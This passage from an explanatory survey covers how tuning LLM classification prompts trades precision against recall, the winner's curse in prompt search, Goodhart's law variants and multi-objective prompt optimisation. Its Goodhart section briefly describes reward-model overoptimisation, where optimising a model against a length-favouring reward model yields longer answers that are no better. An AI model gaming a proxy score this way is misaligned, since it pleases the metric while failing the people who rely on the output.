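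Choudhari and colleagues prefer weighted F1 because one mistake on a rare label can distort the macro average, and because frequent labels matter most on Viator's listing pages. One product is too few to judge how well a prompt handles a label, but weighted F1 would also barely fall if a prompt failed on a rare label every time. Viator had moved to single labels partly because its old system gave less prominent products too little exposure. Errors on rare labels affect the operators of those tours and the travellers who filter for them.

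In medicine, *Ran Score* (2026) supports using macro F1. Tuning a prompt that extracts findings from radiology reports raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.8%, but raised macro F1 from 75.3% to 95.6%. The largest gains were in rare findings. Recall for fractures, for example, rose from 50% to 100%, which matters to patients however accurate the prompt is on common findings.

### More complete records of stroke complications

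In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label free-text notes in a German stroke registry. They treated F1 as the main score and refined the prompt on 1,000 notes with 1,787 correct labels. The second version added rules for clinical inference, a dictionary of abbreviations and guidance on the label hierarchy.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
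| Precision | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| F1 | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Missed labels (estimated) | 298 | 127 |
| False labels (estimated) | 73 | 146 |

Precision was higher than recall at the start, so a gain in recall raised F1 about 1.3 times as much as an equal gain in precision. The new prompt avoided about 171 misses and added about 73 false labels. This may be a good trade-off for a registry that monitors complications, because pneumonia and urinary tract infections appear only in the free text and no other field can make up for a missed label. But the false labels inflate the complication counts that researchers and hospitals use.

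The size of the improvement is less certain. A doctor labelled the notes with GPT-5.2's answers in view, and a senior colleague then reviewed the labels, also with model answers visible. The second prompt's F1 was 92.4% against the reviewed labels but 88.3% against the initial ones, a larger difference than the change of prompt had made. On 300 other notes, the second prompt had a weighted F1 of 96.5%, but the clinicians saw GPT-5.4's labels before they agreed on the correct answers.

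### Who reads the extra papers

The trade-off between precision and recall can be far less favourable when positives are rare. *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025) describes using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to screen 8,323 papers, of which 88 were relevant. To limit false positives, the original prompt told the model to discard a paper when unsure. The model missed 16 relevant papers, so the researchers wrote seven alternative prompts to recover them without adding too many irrelevant ones.

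The last column below shows the estimated time people would need to check every paper the model kept, assuming 89 seconds per paper. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* cites earlier research for that figure.

| Prompt | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 98 | 42.4% | 81.8% | 55.8% | 4 hours |
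| Keep when unsure | 80 | 176 | 31.3% | 90.9% | 46.5% | 6 hours |
| Also explain that misses are worse | 82 | 215 | 27.6% | 93.2% | 42.6% | 7 hours |
| Replace the criteria with "discard only if certain" | 87 | 1,690 | 4.9% | 98.9% | 9.3% | 44 hours |
| GPT-5's rewrite, keep when unsure | 88 | 3,956 | 2.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 100 hours |

Someone choosing by F1 would have kept the original prompt. Yet reversing the rule for unsure cases recovered eight relevant papers and added about two hours of reading, which many review teams would accept. Someone choosing by recall would have picked the last prompt, which found one more relevant paper than the "discard only if certain" prompt but produced 2,266 more false positives.

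The first two rewrites mainly moved the model along its trade-off curve, while d′, which measures how well it separates relevant from irrelevant papers, rose slightly from 3.2 to 3.4. Dropping the explicit criteria lowered d′ to 3.1, so poorer discrimination caused some of the large increase in irrelevant papers that followed.

Better models raised recall with fewer false positives. A rule that kept any paper accepted by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B retained all 88 relevant papers, with only 166 false positives. The study compared the prompts and the model combinations on the same 8,323 papers, so the best results may be somewhat optimistic.

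In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) refined GPT-4o prompts for a review of depression treatments, using 1,045 records in total. They stopped refining a prompt only when it reached 100% recall, meaning that it found every relevant record in the sample. On the 11,939 remaining records, the final prompts kept every study that the reviewers eventually included. With these prompts, people would have had to screen only about 3,000 of those records.

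The team also tested the prompts on two later updates of the review. Precision was only 4% to 20%, so most of the records the reviewers received were irrelevant, but the workload still fell by 79% and 86%. Recall for eventually included studies was again 100%, though the updates contained only one and two such studies. In the second update, the model discarded five of the 12 records that people had wanted to read in full. None of the five ended up in the review, so recall was 58% measured against the records people wanted to read and 100% measured against the studies they included.

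### False alarms in content moderation

A moderation team may have good reason to put precision first. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an LLM that labels samples of a platform's content to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. The team tunes the prompt to minimise the false-alarm rate while keeping recall above a set level.

If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and θ is the true prevalence, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ). At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true value. Missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only 0.01 percentage points, while false alarms raise it by 0.10.

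A false alarm in this system misleads the people who watch the trend but does not remove anyone's post, because separate models enforce the rules. If the same classifier removed content, false alarms would harm users whose posts were removed, and misses would harm the audience. F1 does not show how the errors are divided between those groups. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a more detailed moderation policy raised average F1 from 75.2% to 79.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. That gain could have come from fewer wrongful flags, fewer missed violations or both.

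### How common the trade-off is

These cases show that a prompt can improve one score at another's expense, and the more detailed ones show which instructions were involved. They don't show how common such trade-offs are, because teams choose which results to publish. In most cases, the team also changed several parts of the prompt at once, which makes the cause hard to identify.

Some tuned prompts improve both recall and specificity, the share of negatives correctly rejected. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, researchers tested a tuned prompt on 236 emergency department reports. Average recall rose from 81.0% to 85.9%, and specificity from 92.9% to 94.3%. The margins of error were larger than the gains, but there was no sign of a trade-off.

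In *Testing Automated-Prompt Engineering Strategies for Systematic Literature Review Screening*, MIPROv2 raised GPT-4o's recall on 534 abstracts from 71% to 85%, but the model rejected fewer irrelevant abstracts. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that clearer guidelines for marking disease names fixed some errors but introduced new false positives, although that analysis covered only ten documents.

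The size of the recall gain also varies widely. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* cites an experiment in which prompt optimisation raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model. That experiment used 100 papers on which the models disagreed most, so there was more room for improvement than in an ordinary sample. In the screening study's own benchmark, refining the inclusion criteria improved recall only slightly.

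## Studies of search pressure and the Goodhart reading

A prompt search can run for as long as the user's budget allows, and each extra round gives the optimiser more candidates to choose from. If optimising for a single score does harm because of too much search, a longer search should do more harm. One experiment tested this by varying only the search budget.

### One score at four search budgets

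In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Teo Susnjak used GEPA to tune a prompt that screens titles and abstracts for a review of software defect prediction. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did the screening, and GPT-5-mini used Qwen's errors to revise the prompt. Susnjak divided 1,194 records into 59 for training, 59 for validation and 1,076 for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. The experiment compared GEPA budgets of 2, 6, 12 and 24 full evaluations.

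The target was a utility score, which was 1 for a correct label, 0.4 for a false positive and 0 for a missed paper. Credit was capped for answers without short reasons in the required format. Each score came with a comment. After a miss, the comment was to include papers when uncertain, and after a false positive it was to include only papers that clearly met the criteria.

The table gives test results as the mean and standard deviation over five runs. Its utility column leaves out the formatting cap.

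| Budget | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share included | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.791 ± 0.003 | 0.896 ± 0.006 | 0.840 ± 0.004 | 0.704 ± 0.005 | 0.847 ± 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.762 ± 0.052 | 0.938 ± 0.033 | 0.839 ± 0.019 | 0.768 ± 0.075 | 0.850 ± 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.792 ± 0.072 | 0.907 ± 0.050 | 0.842 ± 0.021 | 0.719 ± 0.105 | 0.849 ± 0.016 |
| 12 | 0.799 ± 0.043 | 0.905 ± 0.030 | 0.848 ± 0.011 | 0.706 ± 0.060 | 0.855 ± 0.007 |
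| 24 | 0.811 ± 0.071 | 0.855 ± 0.050 | 0.829 ± 0.021 | 0.661 ± 0.091 | 0.832 ± 0.019 |

About 62% of the records were relevant, so a prompt that included every record would have an F1 of 0.77. The starting prompt scored only 0.07 above that, and F1 varied by less than 0.02 across the four budgets.

The smallest budget gave the highest recall by including more papers. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the averages, rose from 39% to 49%, and F1 did not change. Sensitivity, d′, was 1.54 for the starting prompt and 1.57 at budget 2, so the search mostly moved the model along its trade-off curve. One optimised prompt that Susnjak reproduces tells the model to include a paper if its peer-review status is unclear, which would lead to more inclusions.

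Budget 12 had the best average F1 and utility, with a d′ of 1.62. At budget 24 the model included fewer papers, recall fell below the starting prompt's, and d′ was 1.46. Averaging runs with different operating points lowers d′ slightly, so part of the drop in d′ may be an artefact.

The spreads are as large as many of these differences. With five runs, an average difference from the starting prompt has to be about 1.24 times its standard deviation to reach the usual 5% significance level. Of the 24 average differences that Susnjak lists, only the utility gain at budget 12 reaches that threshold (0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.005), and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24. The fall in utility at budget 24 was larger, at 0.015, but its standard deviation was 0.018.

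Susnjak suggests that the longest search may have over-specialised to the 59 validation examples, but notes that the result does not prove that larger budgets always overfit. The explanation is plausible because, on 59 examples, a prompt's utility has a standard error of about 0.04, which is more than the whole range of average test utilities in the table. But the published tables give only test scores, so they cannot show whether the validation score kept rising between budgets 12 and 24 while the test score fell, which would be evidence of over-specialisation.

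The best budget also depends on how much credit a false positive gets. Susnjak recalculated the utilities from the same results with other values for this credit. Budget 12 led when a false positive earned 0.2 or 0.4, and budget 2 led when it earned 0.6. Budget 24 came last each time. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the budget. An optimised prompt for GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.833 accuracy, compared with 0.797 for Qwen at its best budget.

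### The winner's curse

A longer search would raise the best validation score even if all the prompts were equally good, because each prompt's score on a sample is partly luck. Choosing the highest score favours lucky prompts, which tend to score lower on new data. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

Suppose several prompts all have a true precision of 75%, and each labels 40 items positive. The standard error of each measured precision is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or about 0.07. The highest of ten independent scores lies about 1.5 standard errors above the true value on average, so the winner appears to have a precision of about 85%. The exact binomial calculation gives these figures:

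| Prompts compared | Average measured precision of the winner | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 79% | 75% |
| 10 | 85% | 75% |
| 100 | 91% | 75% |

This calculation gives every prompt its own 40 items. Real optimisers usually score candidates on the same validation set, where similar prompts label many of the same items positive. If those items happen to be easy, the prompts' scores rise together, so this shared luck does not affect which prompt wins. If the sampling errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation in the winner's score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten prompts would appear to have a precision of about 80% instead of 85%.

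The remedy is to compute the final score on held-out examples, so that selecting the prompt does not bias the estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this reason differs from the usual one in machine learning, which is that a model may have learned the answers to the examples it was trained on. A prompt search does not change the model's weights, so that risk does not arise.

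Choosing a threshold by F1 is especially prone to the winner's curse, as Lipton and colleagues show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), another version of the paper with the half-of-maximum-F1 theorem. Their example is again the classifier with no information, whose best strategy for F1 is to label everything positive. With 50 items, five of them positive, that gives an F1 of 0.18. Labelling only the top-scoring item positive usually gives zero, but there is a 10% chance that this item is a real positive, and F1 is then 0.33. A search on these 50 items can therefore choose a threshold at the opposite extreme from the best one because of a single lucky label.

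A somewhat larger sample does not make this accident less likely. The risk persists until the sample reaches about (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the prevalence. That is 90 items at a prevalence of 10% and 9,900 at 1%. Lipton and colleagues also ran simulations with a million items each. As prevalence fell, the chosen threshold still shifted from labelling nearly everything positive to labelling almost nothing positive. When accuracy is the target, the chance of choosing the wrong threshold falls exponentially with sample size, and the most likely wrong choices are close to the best one. The proof is about thresholds, but a prompt that labels very few items positive can benefit from the same kind of luck.

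### How optimised prompts do on new data

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the inflation for GEPA on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted by what the customer wants.

| Validation examples | Reported gain | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 13.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 256 | 5.1 points | 0.5 points |

Both searches had a budget of 4,000 scored answers, enough for at most 62 passes through the smaller validation set or 15 through the larger one. The larger set therefore reduced inflation partly by limiting the number of candidates, which may also be why the real gain was smaller.

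Very small validation sets also distort the starting prompt's score. In one group of runs with 16-example sets, that score was anywhere from 30 points too low to 7 points too high, so a low baseline score could make optimisation appear to have produced a large improvement. Six to nine candidates tied for first in these tests, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them.

A prompt's score can be inflated even if the optimiser did not reject a better prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the final prompt from each of 12 searches with every other candidate from the same search, using 1,000 test examples. To avoid another winner's curse, it picked the best alternative on one half of the test data and compared it with the final prompt on the other half. The estimated loss from the optimiser's choice was −0.001, and the data ruled out a loss above 0.011, so the searches had not found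 a noticeably better prompt.

More candidates can also bring real improvements. On a logic task called Web of Lies, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that generating five variants per step and validating them did significantly better than accepting each new prompt unchecked (p = 0.0014), but validating a single variant did not (p = 0.44). This suggests the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from blocking bad ones. However, many of the study's other experiments showed no gain from validation.

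On some tasks, prompt search has little room to improve results. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. On one set of 190 problems, all six optimisation methods tied. The paper also notes that existing optimisers return the best-scoring candidate without a paired comparison against the original prompt. If no candidate is actually better than the original, the winner's lead is due to chance.

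A long search can also change what the prompts contain. *TextReg* (2026) describes "prompt distributional overfitting", in which prompts grow longer, accumulate rules for particular cases and do worse on inputs unlike the training examples. The optimised prompt that Susnjak reproduces shows some of this growth, as it adds build breakage and security bugs as topics to include. Such rules may be correct, but a rule based on a few examples can fail on other inputs, and testing on more data from the same source may not reveal the problem.

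Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, report that prompts optimised for one benchmark often fail to transfer to another benchmark or model. To find the cause, they examined about 20,000 comparisons from DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 reasoning benchmarks. For each search step, they recorded how the prompt changed and how accuracy changed on a fixed set of questions.

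The main analysis included 60 tests of whether a type of edit was associated with higher or lower accuracy. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both concerned tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Adding redundant or irrelevant text was associated with a 6.0-point fall in accuracy, and adding prompts to self-monitor with a 6.2-point rise.

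Gong and Wen conclude that failures are systematic, not random, but the two surviving associations support this only modestly. The analysis is observational, and optimisers may add certain instructions when a prompt is already performing poorly, which could explain the associations. On the mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy started at 97%, so most changes could only lower it. The study measures accuracy, so it cannot show whether a precision target transfers worse than a recall target.

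Prompts can generalise from small samples in principle. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the gap between a prompt's score on its search examples and its score on new data, and these limits remain informative when data are scarce. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the score itself by repeating the selection and scoring on separate splits of the data. Its estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of the reference value across four budgets.

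### Goodhart's law and its variants

People often describe the damage from pursuing a single score as an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation, and distinguishes four kinds.

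In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The winner's curse is the same effect, with the validation score as the proxy for the score on all future data.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches extreme cases in which the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. For example, a formula fitted to moderate wind speeds may fail in a storm.

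In **causal** Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, another party with different goals exploits the proxy. In the story of the "cobra effect", a bounty on dead cobras leads people to breed them. An ordinary prompt search does not involve another party of this kind.

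The regressional kind is the easiest to correct for, because its size can be estimated. Suppose the true precision of candidate prompts varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 7 points. If both are normally distributed, on average 3² / (3² + 7²), or about 16%, of a prompt's apparent advantage is real. A prompt that looks ten points better than average is then likely to be about 1.6 points better. Selection still helps, but by much less than the scores suggest.

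### When more optimisation harms the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when stricter selection stops helping or does harm. They write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and examine G among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, or how often very large values occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. These results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

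| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

The fall in the third row occurs because the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. A candidate with a poor true score needs a larger error to reach the top group, so it can overshoot enough to rank above good candidates. With extreme selection, almost all candidates in the top group are there because of huge errors, so their true scores are no better than average.

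Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the measure's error to depend on the goal. They call the Goodhart effect benign if the goal keeps improving although the measure becomes less informative about it, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. If the goal and the error are jointly normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even when the two are correlated. They also construct a strong case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

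Precision, recall and F1 all lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot follow a power law. If all the candidate prompts label a similar number of items positive, the errors in their measured precision roughly follow bell curves of the same width. A longer search should then bring diminishing real gains but should not lower true precision on average. A real decline like the one at budget 24 in the screening experiment would need a cause beyond this simple sampling luck, such as over-specialised rules or larger errors for worse prompts.

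Precision can easily meet that last condition, because its error depends on how many items a prompt labels positive. Suppose each prompt is scored on its own sample. Some prompts label 40 items positive with a true precision of 80%, and others label only four, with a true precision of 70%. A prompt that labels four has a 24% chance of getting all four right and scoring 100%, while a prompt that labels 40 almost never scores 100%.

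| Prompts of each type | Chance that a cautious prompt wins | Average true precision of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 77% |
| 10 | 93% | 71% |

Here a longer search lowers true precision. The selected prompt also has very low recall. On small validation sets, optimising for precision is particularly prone to this problem.

### Three explanations for a worse result

When a prompt search improves its target but leaves the user worse off, scores on new data help distinguish the three possible explanations.

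| Explanation | Target score on new data | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Different operating point | Stays higher | Another score, such as recall |
| Score inflated by chance | Falls back | The target score itself |
| Target misstates the goal | Stays higher | Something the user wanted but the target left out |

Scores alone don't show whether a prompt has moved to a different operating point or the goal was misstated, because that depends on what the user wants. For example, GPT-5's rewritten screening prompt had perfect recall but kept thousands of irrelevant papers. A team without time to read them would need a target that also counted the workload.

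A target can also differ from the goal when it is only a proxy for the score of interest. *GFlowPO* (2026) considered selecting prompts by the probability that the model gave to the correct answers in the training data. Across 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks, this probability correlated less closely with test accuracy than training accuracy did. *GFlowPO* therefore used training accuracy as its target.

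In the screening experiment, the result at budget 2 fits the first row of the table, because the model found more relevant papers and raised more false alarms with little change in sensitivity. If the decline at budget 24 was real, that result fits the second row better, because the utility GEPA was optimising fell on new data.

The PromptFlow result, in which targeting precision lowered recall and F1, is also best explained by a change in operating point. More cautious labelling would produce the same pattern even if precision were measured perfectly. Sampling luck mainly makes the precision gain less certain. It could also have favoured prompts that used some categories very rarely, but this is less likely with 1,400 texts than with a few dozen.

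The target also failed to match the goal of any user who wanted to maintain F1. Lower recall may be acceptable, though, to a user who can act on only a few results and needs them to be right.

Wang and colleagues do not mention Goodhart's law, and it describes the fall in recall poorly. A Goodhart effect requires a proxy that tracked the goal before optimisation. Precision was never a proxy for recall, since raising one usually lowers the other.

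The case for the term "Goodhart" is stronger if the goal is F1. Among ordinary prompts, precision and F1 may well rise together, because clearer instructions improve both. In this invented set of four prompts, the last two have the same precision and recall as two thresholds in the 1,000-item example.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Clearer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
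| Clearest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Very cautious | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Someone who had seen only the first three prompts could reasonably use precision as a proxy for F1. A search for the highest precision would then select the cautious prompt, for which high precision no longer indicates high F1. This is extremal Goodhart, and it could happen even with unlimited data.

Sampling error is another reason to use the term. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, because the score on a sample is a proxy for the score on all the data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) likewise treats the error from finite data as a source of misspecification, alongside the difficulty of writing down what the developer wants. On this reading, every prompt search on a limited sample involves some Goodhart effect, including searches for recall and F1, so sampling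 error does not explain why recall and F1 fell only when precision was the target.

To test the extremal explanation, a study could measure precision and F1 on held-out data for every candidate in a search, as *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* did with its own score. If F1 rose with precision among most candidates but fell among those with the highest precision, then precision was a useful proxy that failed under selection. If F1 fell steadily as precision rose, precision was a bad proxy from the start.

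## Tests of objectives that hold several metrics in view

F1 fixes the balance between precision and recall, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different objective. The simplest alternative scores each answer separately and gives partial credit for the less serious kind of error.

### Partial credit for the less serious error

In the screening experiment from *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, a correct label earned 1 point, a false positive 0.4 and a missed paper 0. If the classifier is calibrated, these scores imply a threshold. Suppose a paper has a probability p of being relevant and a false positive earns a credit of c:

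1. Including the paper earns 1 if it is relevant and c if it is not, so the expected score is p + (1 − p)c.
2. Excluding it earns 1 if it is irrelevant and 0 if it is relevant, so the expected score is 1 − p.
3. Including it is at least as good when p + (1 − p)c ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to p ≥ (1 − c) / (2 − c).

A credit of 0.4 therefore puts the threshold at 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. The next table applies other credits to the 1,000-item example.

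| Credit for a false positive | Threshold | Groups labelled positive | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | all | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Changing the credit moves the best operating point along the trade-off curve. A search can still find a prompt with a better curve, because the score also rises when a prompt separates positives from negatives better, but the choice of credit does not make finding one more likely.

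This threshold does not depend on the other items in the batch, unlike the F1 threshold, which is half the best achievable F1. The two are equal, at 0.375, when the best F1 is 0.75. F1 in the screening experiment was about 0.85, which would put the F1 threshold near 0.42, so the 0.4 credit favoured recall slightly more than an F1 target would have. The score is also an average over single items, so DSPy can use it without modification.

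Other scoring rules can shift the threshold by accident. The tutorial version of the metric caps the score at 0.6 when the model gives no reasons for its label. A correct answer then scores 0.6 instead of 1, while a false positive still scores 0.4. For a model that never gave reasons, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

Susnjak describes the credit of 0.4 as a policy choice, not a recommended default, and suggests also trying 0.2 and 0.6. That range is too narrow when positives are rare. With a credit of 0.4, each relevant paper that a prompt keeps adds 1 point relative to rejecting everything, and each irrelevant one subtracts 0.6, so the prompt scores better than rejecting everything only if its precision is above 37.5%. In the earlier example with 88 relevant papers among 8,323, the "keep when unsure" prompt had a precision of 31.3%, so it would score worse than a prompt that discarded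 every paper.

The next table shows which of the five prompts listed for that example each objective would select.

| Objective | Prompt selected | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, or a credit of 0.2 to 0.6 | Original | 72 | 98 |
| F3, or a credit of 0.90 to 0.94 | Keep when unsure | 80 | 176 |
| Highest precision with recall of at least 90% | Keep when unsure | 80 | 176 |
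| Highest precision with recall of at least 95% | Discard only if certain | 87 | 1,690 |
| Recall | GPT-5's rewrite | 88 | 3,956 |

A team can set the credit based on its own workload. With a credit of 0.9, a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, so at 89 seconds per paper, the team would spend up to 15 minutes reading irrelevant papers to recover one relevant paper.

Some objectives weight error rates instead of single errors, which has a different effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that detect malicious requests from a model's internal activations. Its weighted error score counts false positives on one kind of benign prompt ten times as heavily as misses. If a score of this kind covers a single dataset with prevalence b, the threshold satisfies

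p / (1 − p) = 10 × b / (1 − b).

This gives a threshold of 0.91 when half the items are positive, 0.53 when 10% are, and 0.09 when 1% are. The same tenfold weight therefore makes a classifier very cautious on balanced data and fairly permissive when positives are rare. The researchers used their score to set thresholds for the probes, but could not set them this way for prompted classifiers.

### A floor under one metric

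A user may find it easier to set a minimum recall than a weight for each type of error. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for screening papers, suggests that a useful model would have recall above 0.95 and precision around 0.50, assuming a researcher checks the papers the model includes.

*Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025) defines two versions of this objective. One maximises precision while keeping recall at or above a required level α, and the other maximises recall while keeping precision at or above α. The method trains a classifier's weights and does not search over prompts. Training normally follows gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect the objective. Precision and recall depend on yes-or-no decisions, so a small change usually has no effect on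 them.

The usual remedy replaces each decision with a smooth curve, but this can make an achievable floor appear impossible. In a simple example, Peng and colleagues show that precision under one such approximation never reaches 0.8, even though the real classifier can meet a floor of 0.9. They instead add a variable for each decision and tie it to the classifier's score with a continuous equation that preserves the exact decision. They report better results than existing methods on image, text and tabular data.

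Prompt optimisers do not need gradients, so they avoid the approximation problem. They still have to find a prompt that meets the floor. This is harder for a precision floor than for a recall floor, which a prompt can always meet by labelling everything positive.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, provide a version for prompts. Their algorithm, GENSEC, starts with a fixed list of candidates and a limited number of evaluations:

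1. It tests the remaining prompts on some examples and estimates each prompt's main score and its score on the constrained metric.
2. It ranks the prompts that appear to meet the floor by their main score. Below them it places the others, ranked by how close they come to the floor.
3. It drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next share of the budget on the rest, until one remains.

For one version of the algorithm, Li and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing the wrong prompt falls exponentially with the number of evaluations. The bound is weaker when the best prompt meets the floor by only a small margin. If that margin is the smallest gap the algorithm has to detect, halving it roughly quadruples the evaluations needed for the same guarantee.

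A test of GENSEC on news summaries used overlap with a reference summary as the main score and set a floor on brevity. With 100 candidate prompts and enough evaluations, GENSEC recovered over 80% of the best permitted prompt's score in one setting and over 90% in another. Spreading the evaluations evenly across the candidates recovered only 20% to 50%. But these figures count a prompt as acceptable if it reaches 90% of the required level. With the same tolerance, a prompt with 85.5% recall would pass a recall floor of 95%.

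Li and colleagues say they know of no earlier prompt optimisation study with hard constraints, and they did not test classification. GENSEC averages scores over individual examples, which suits recall (an average over real positives) and the false-alarm rate (an average over real negatives) but not precision. Minimising the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall also maximises precision, so a screening team could require a minimum recall and minimise the false-alarm rate.

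An objective that uses precision directly has to be computed over the whole batch. *ArtifactLens* (2026), which uses vision-language models to detect visual artefacts, points out that DSPy's restriction to single-example metrics is an implementation choice. Its code modifies COPRO, a DSPy optimiser that rewrites instructions, to accept metrics such as F1. The same change would allow an objective that sets a floor on precision.

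A prompt can easily pass a recall floor by luck when the sample is small. A prompt with a true recall of 90% has a 39% chance of measuring at least 95% on 20 positives, and a 6% chance on 100. If ten such prompts had independent results on 20 positives, at least one would almost certainly pass. To show with 95% confidence that its recall exceeds 95%, a prompt would have to find all of 59 held-out positives. If 10% of items are positive, getting 59 positives means labelling about 590 randomly chosen items.

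A recall floor mainly determines where on the curve the chosen prompt lies. When the prompts are widely spaced along the curve, a small change in the floor can have a large effect. In the 8,323-paper example, raising the floor from 90% to 95% adds 1,514 irrelevant papers, because none of the five prompts has recall between 93.2% and 98.9%.

### Searching for a set of trade-offs

Weights and floors require the user to decide how to trade off the metrics before the search. A Pareto search returns several prompts, so the user can decide afterwards. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto front. All five prompts in the screening example are on the front for precision and recall, because each gain in recall comes with a loss of precision.

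A weighted sum can miss part of the front. *MODP* (Nema and Giakoumakis, 2025) chooses prompts by multiplying each objective by a weight and adding the results. With precision and recall as the objectives in the screening example, no pair of positive weights would select the "discard only if certain" prompt, because either the prompt below it in recall or the one above it would always score higher. Yet a team might want that prompt, since it found 87 of the 88 relevant papers with less than half the reading that the last prompt required.

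Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, avoid weights by training a small language model to write prompts from comparisons alone. Their method, ParetoPrompt, repeats these steps:

1. The prompt-writing model produces two prompts for the same training input.
2. A second model performs the task with each prompt, and the program scores the results on every objective.
3. If one prompt dominates, training makes the writer more likely to produce it and less likely to produce the other.
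4. If neither dominates, training discourages the writer from strongly favouring either one, which keeps the prompts varied.

The update uses h, which measures how far the writer's preference for the first prompt over the second has shifted since a reference version of the writer. It is the change in the first prompt's log-probability minus the change in the second's. In the better-performing variant, the loss is (h − 1/(2τ))² when the first prompt dominates, which pulls h towards the positive value 1/(2τ). When neither prompt dominates, the loss is λ × max(|h| − ε, 0), where λ sets its strength, so shifts of up to ε in either direction add no loss.

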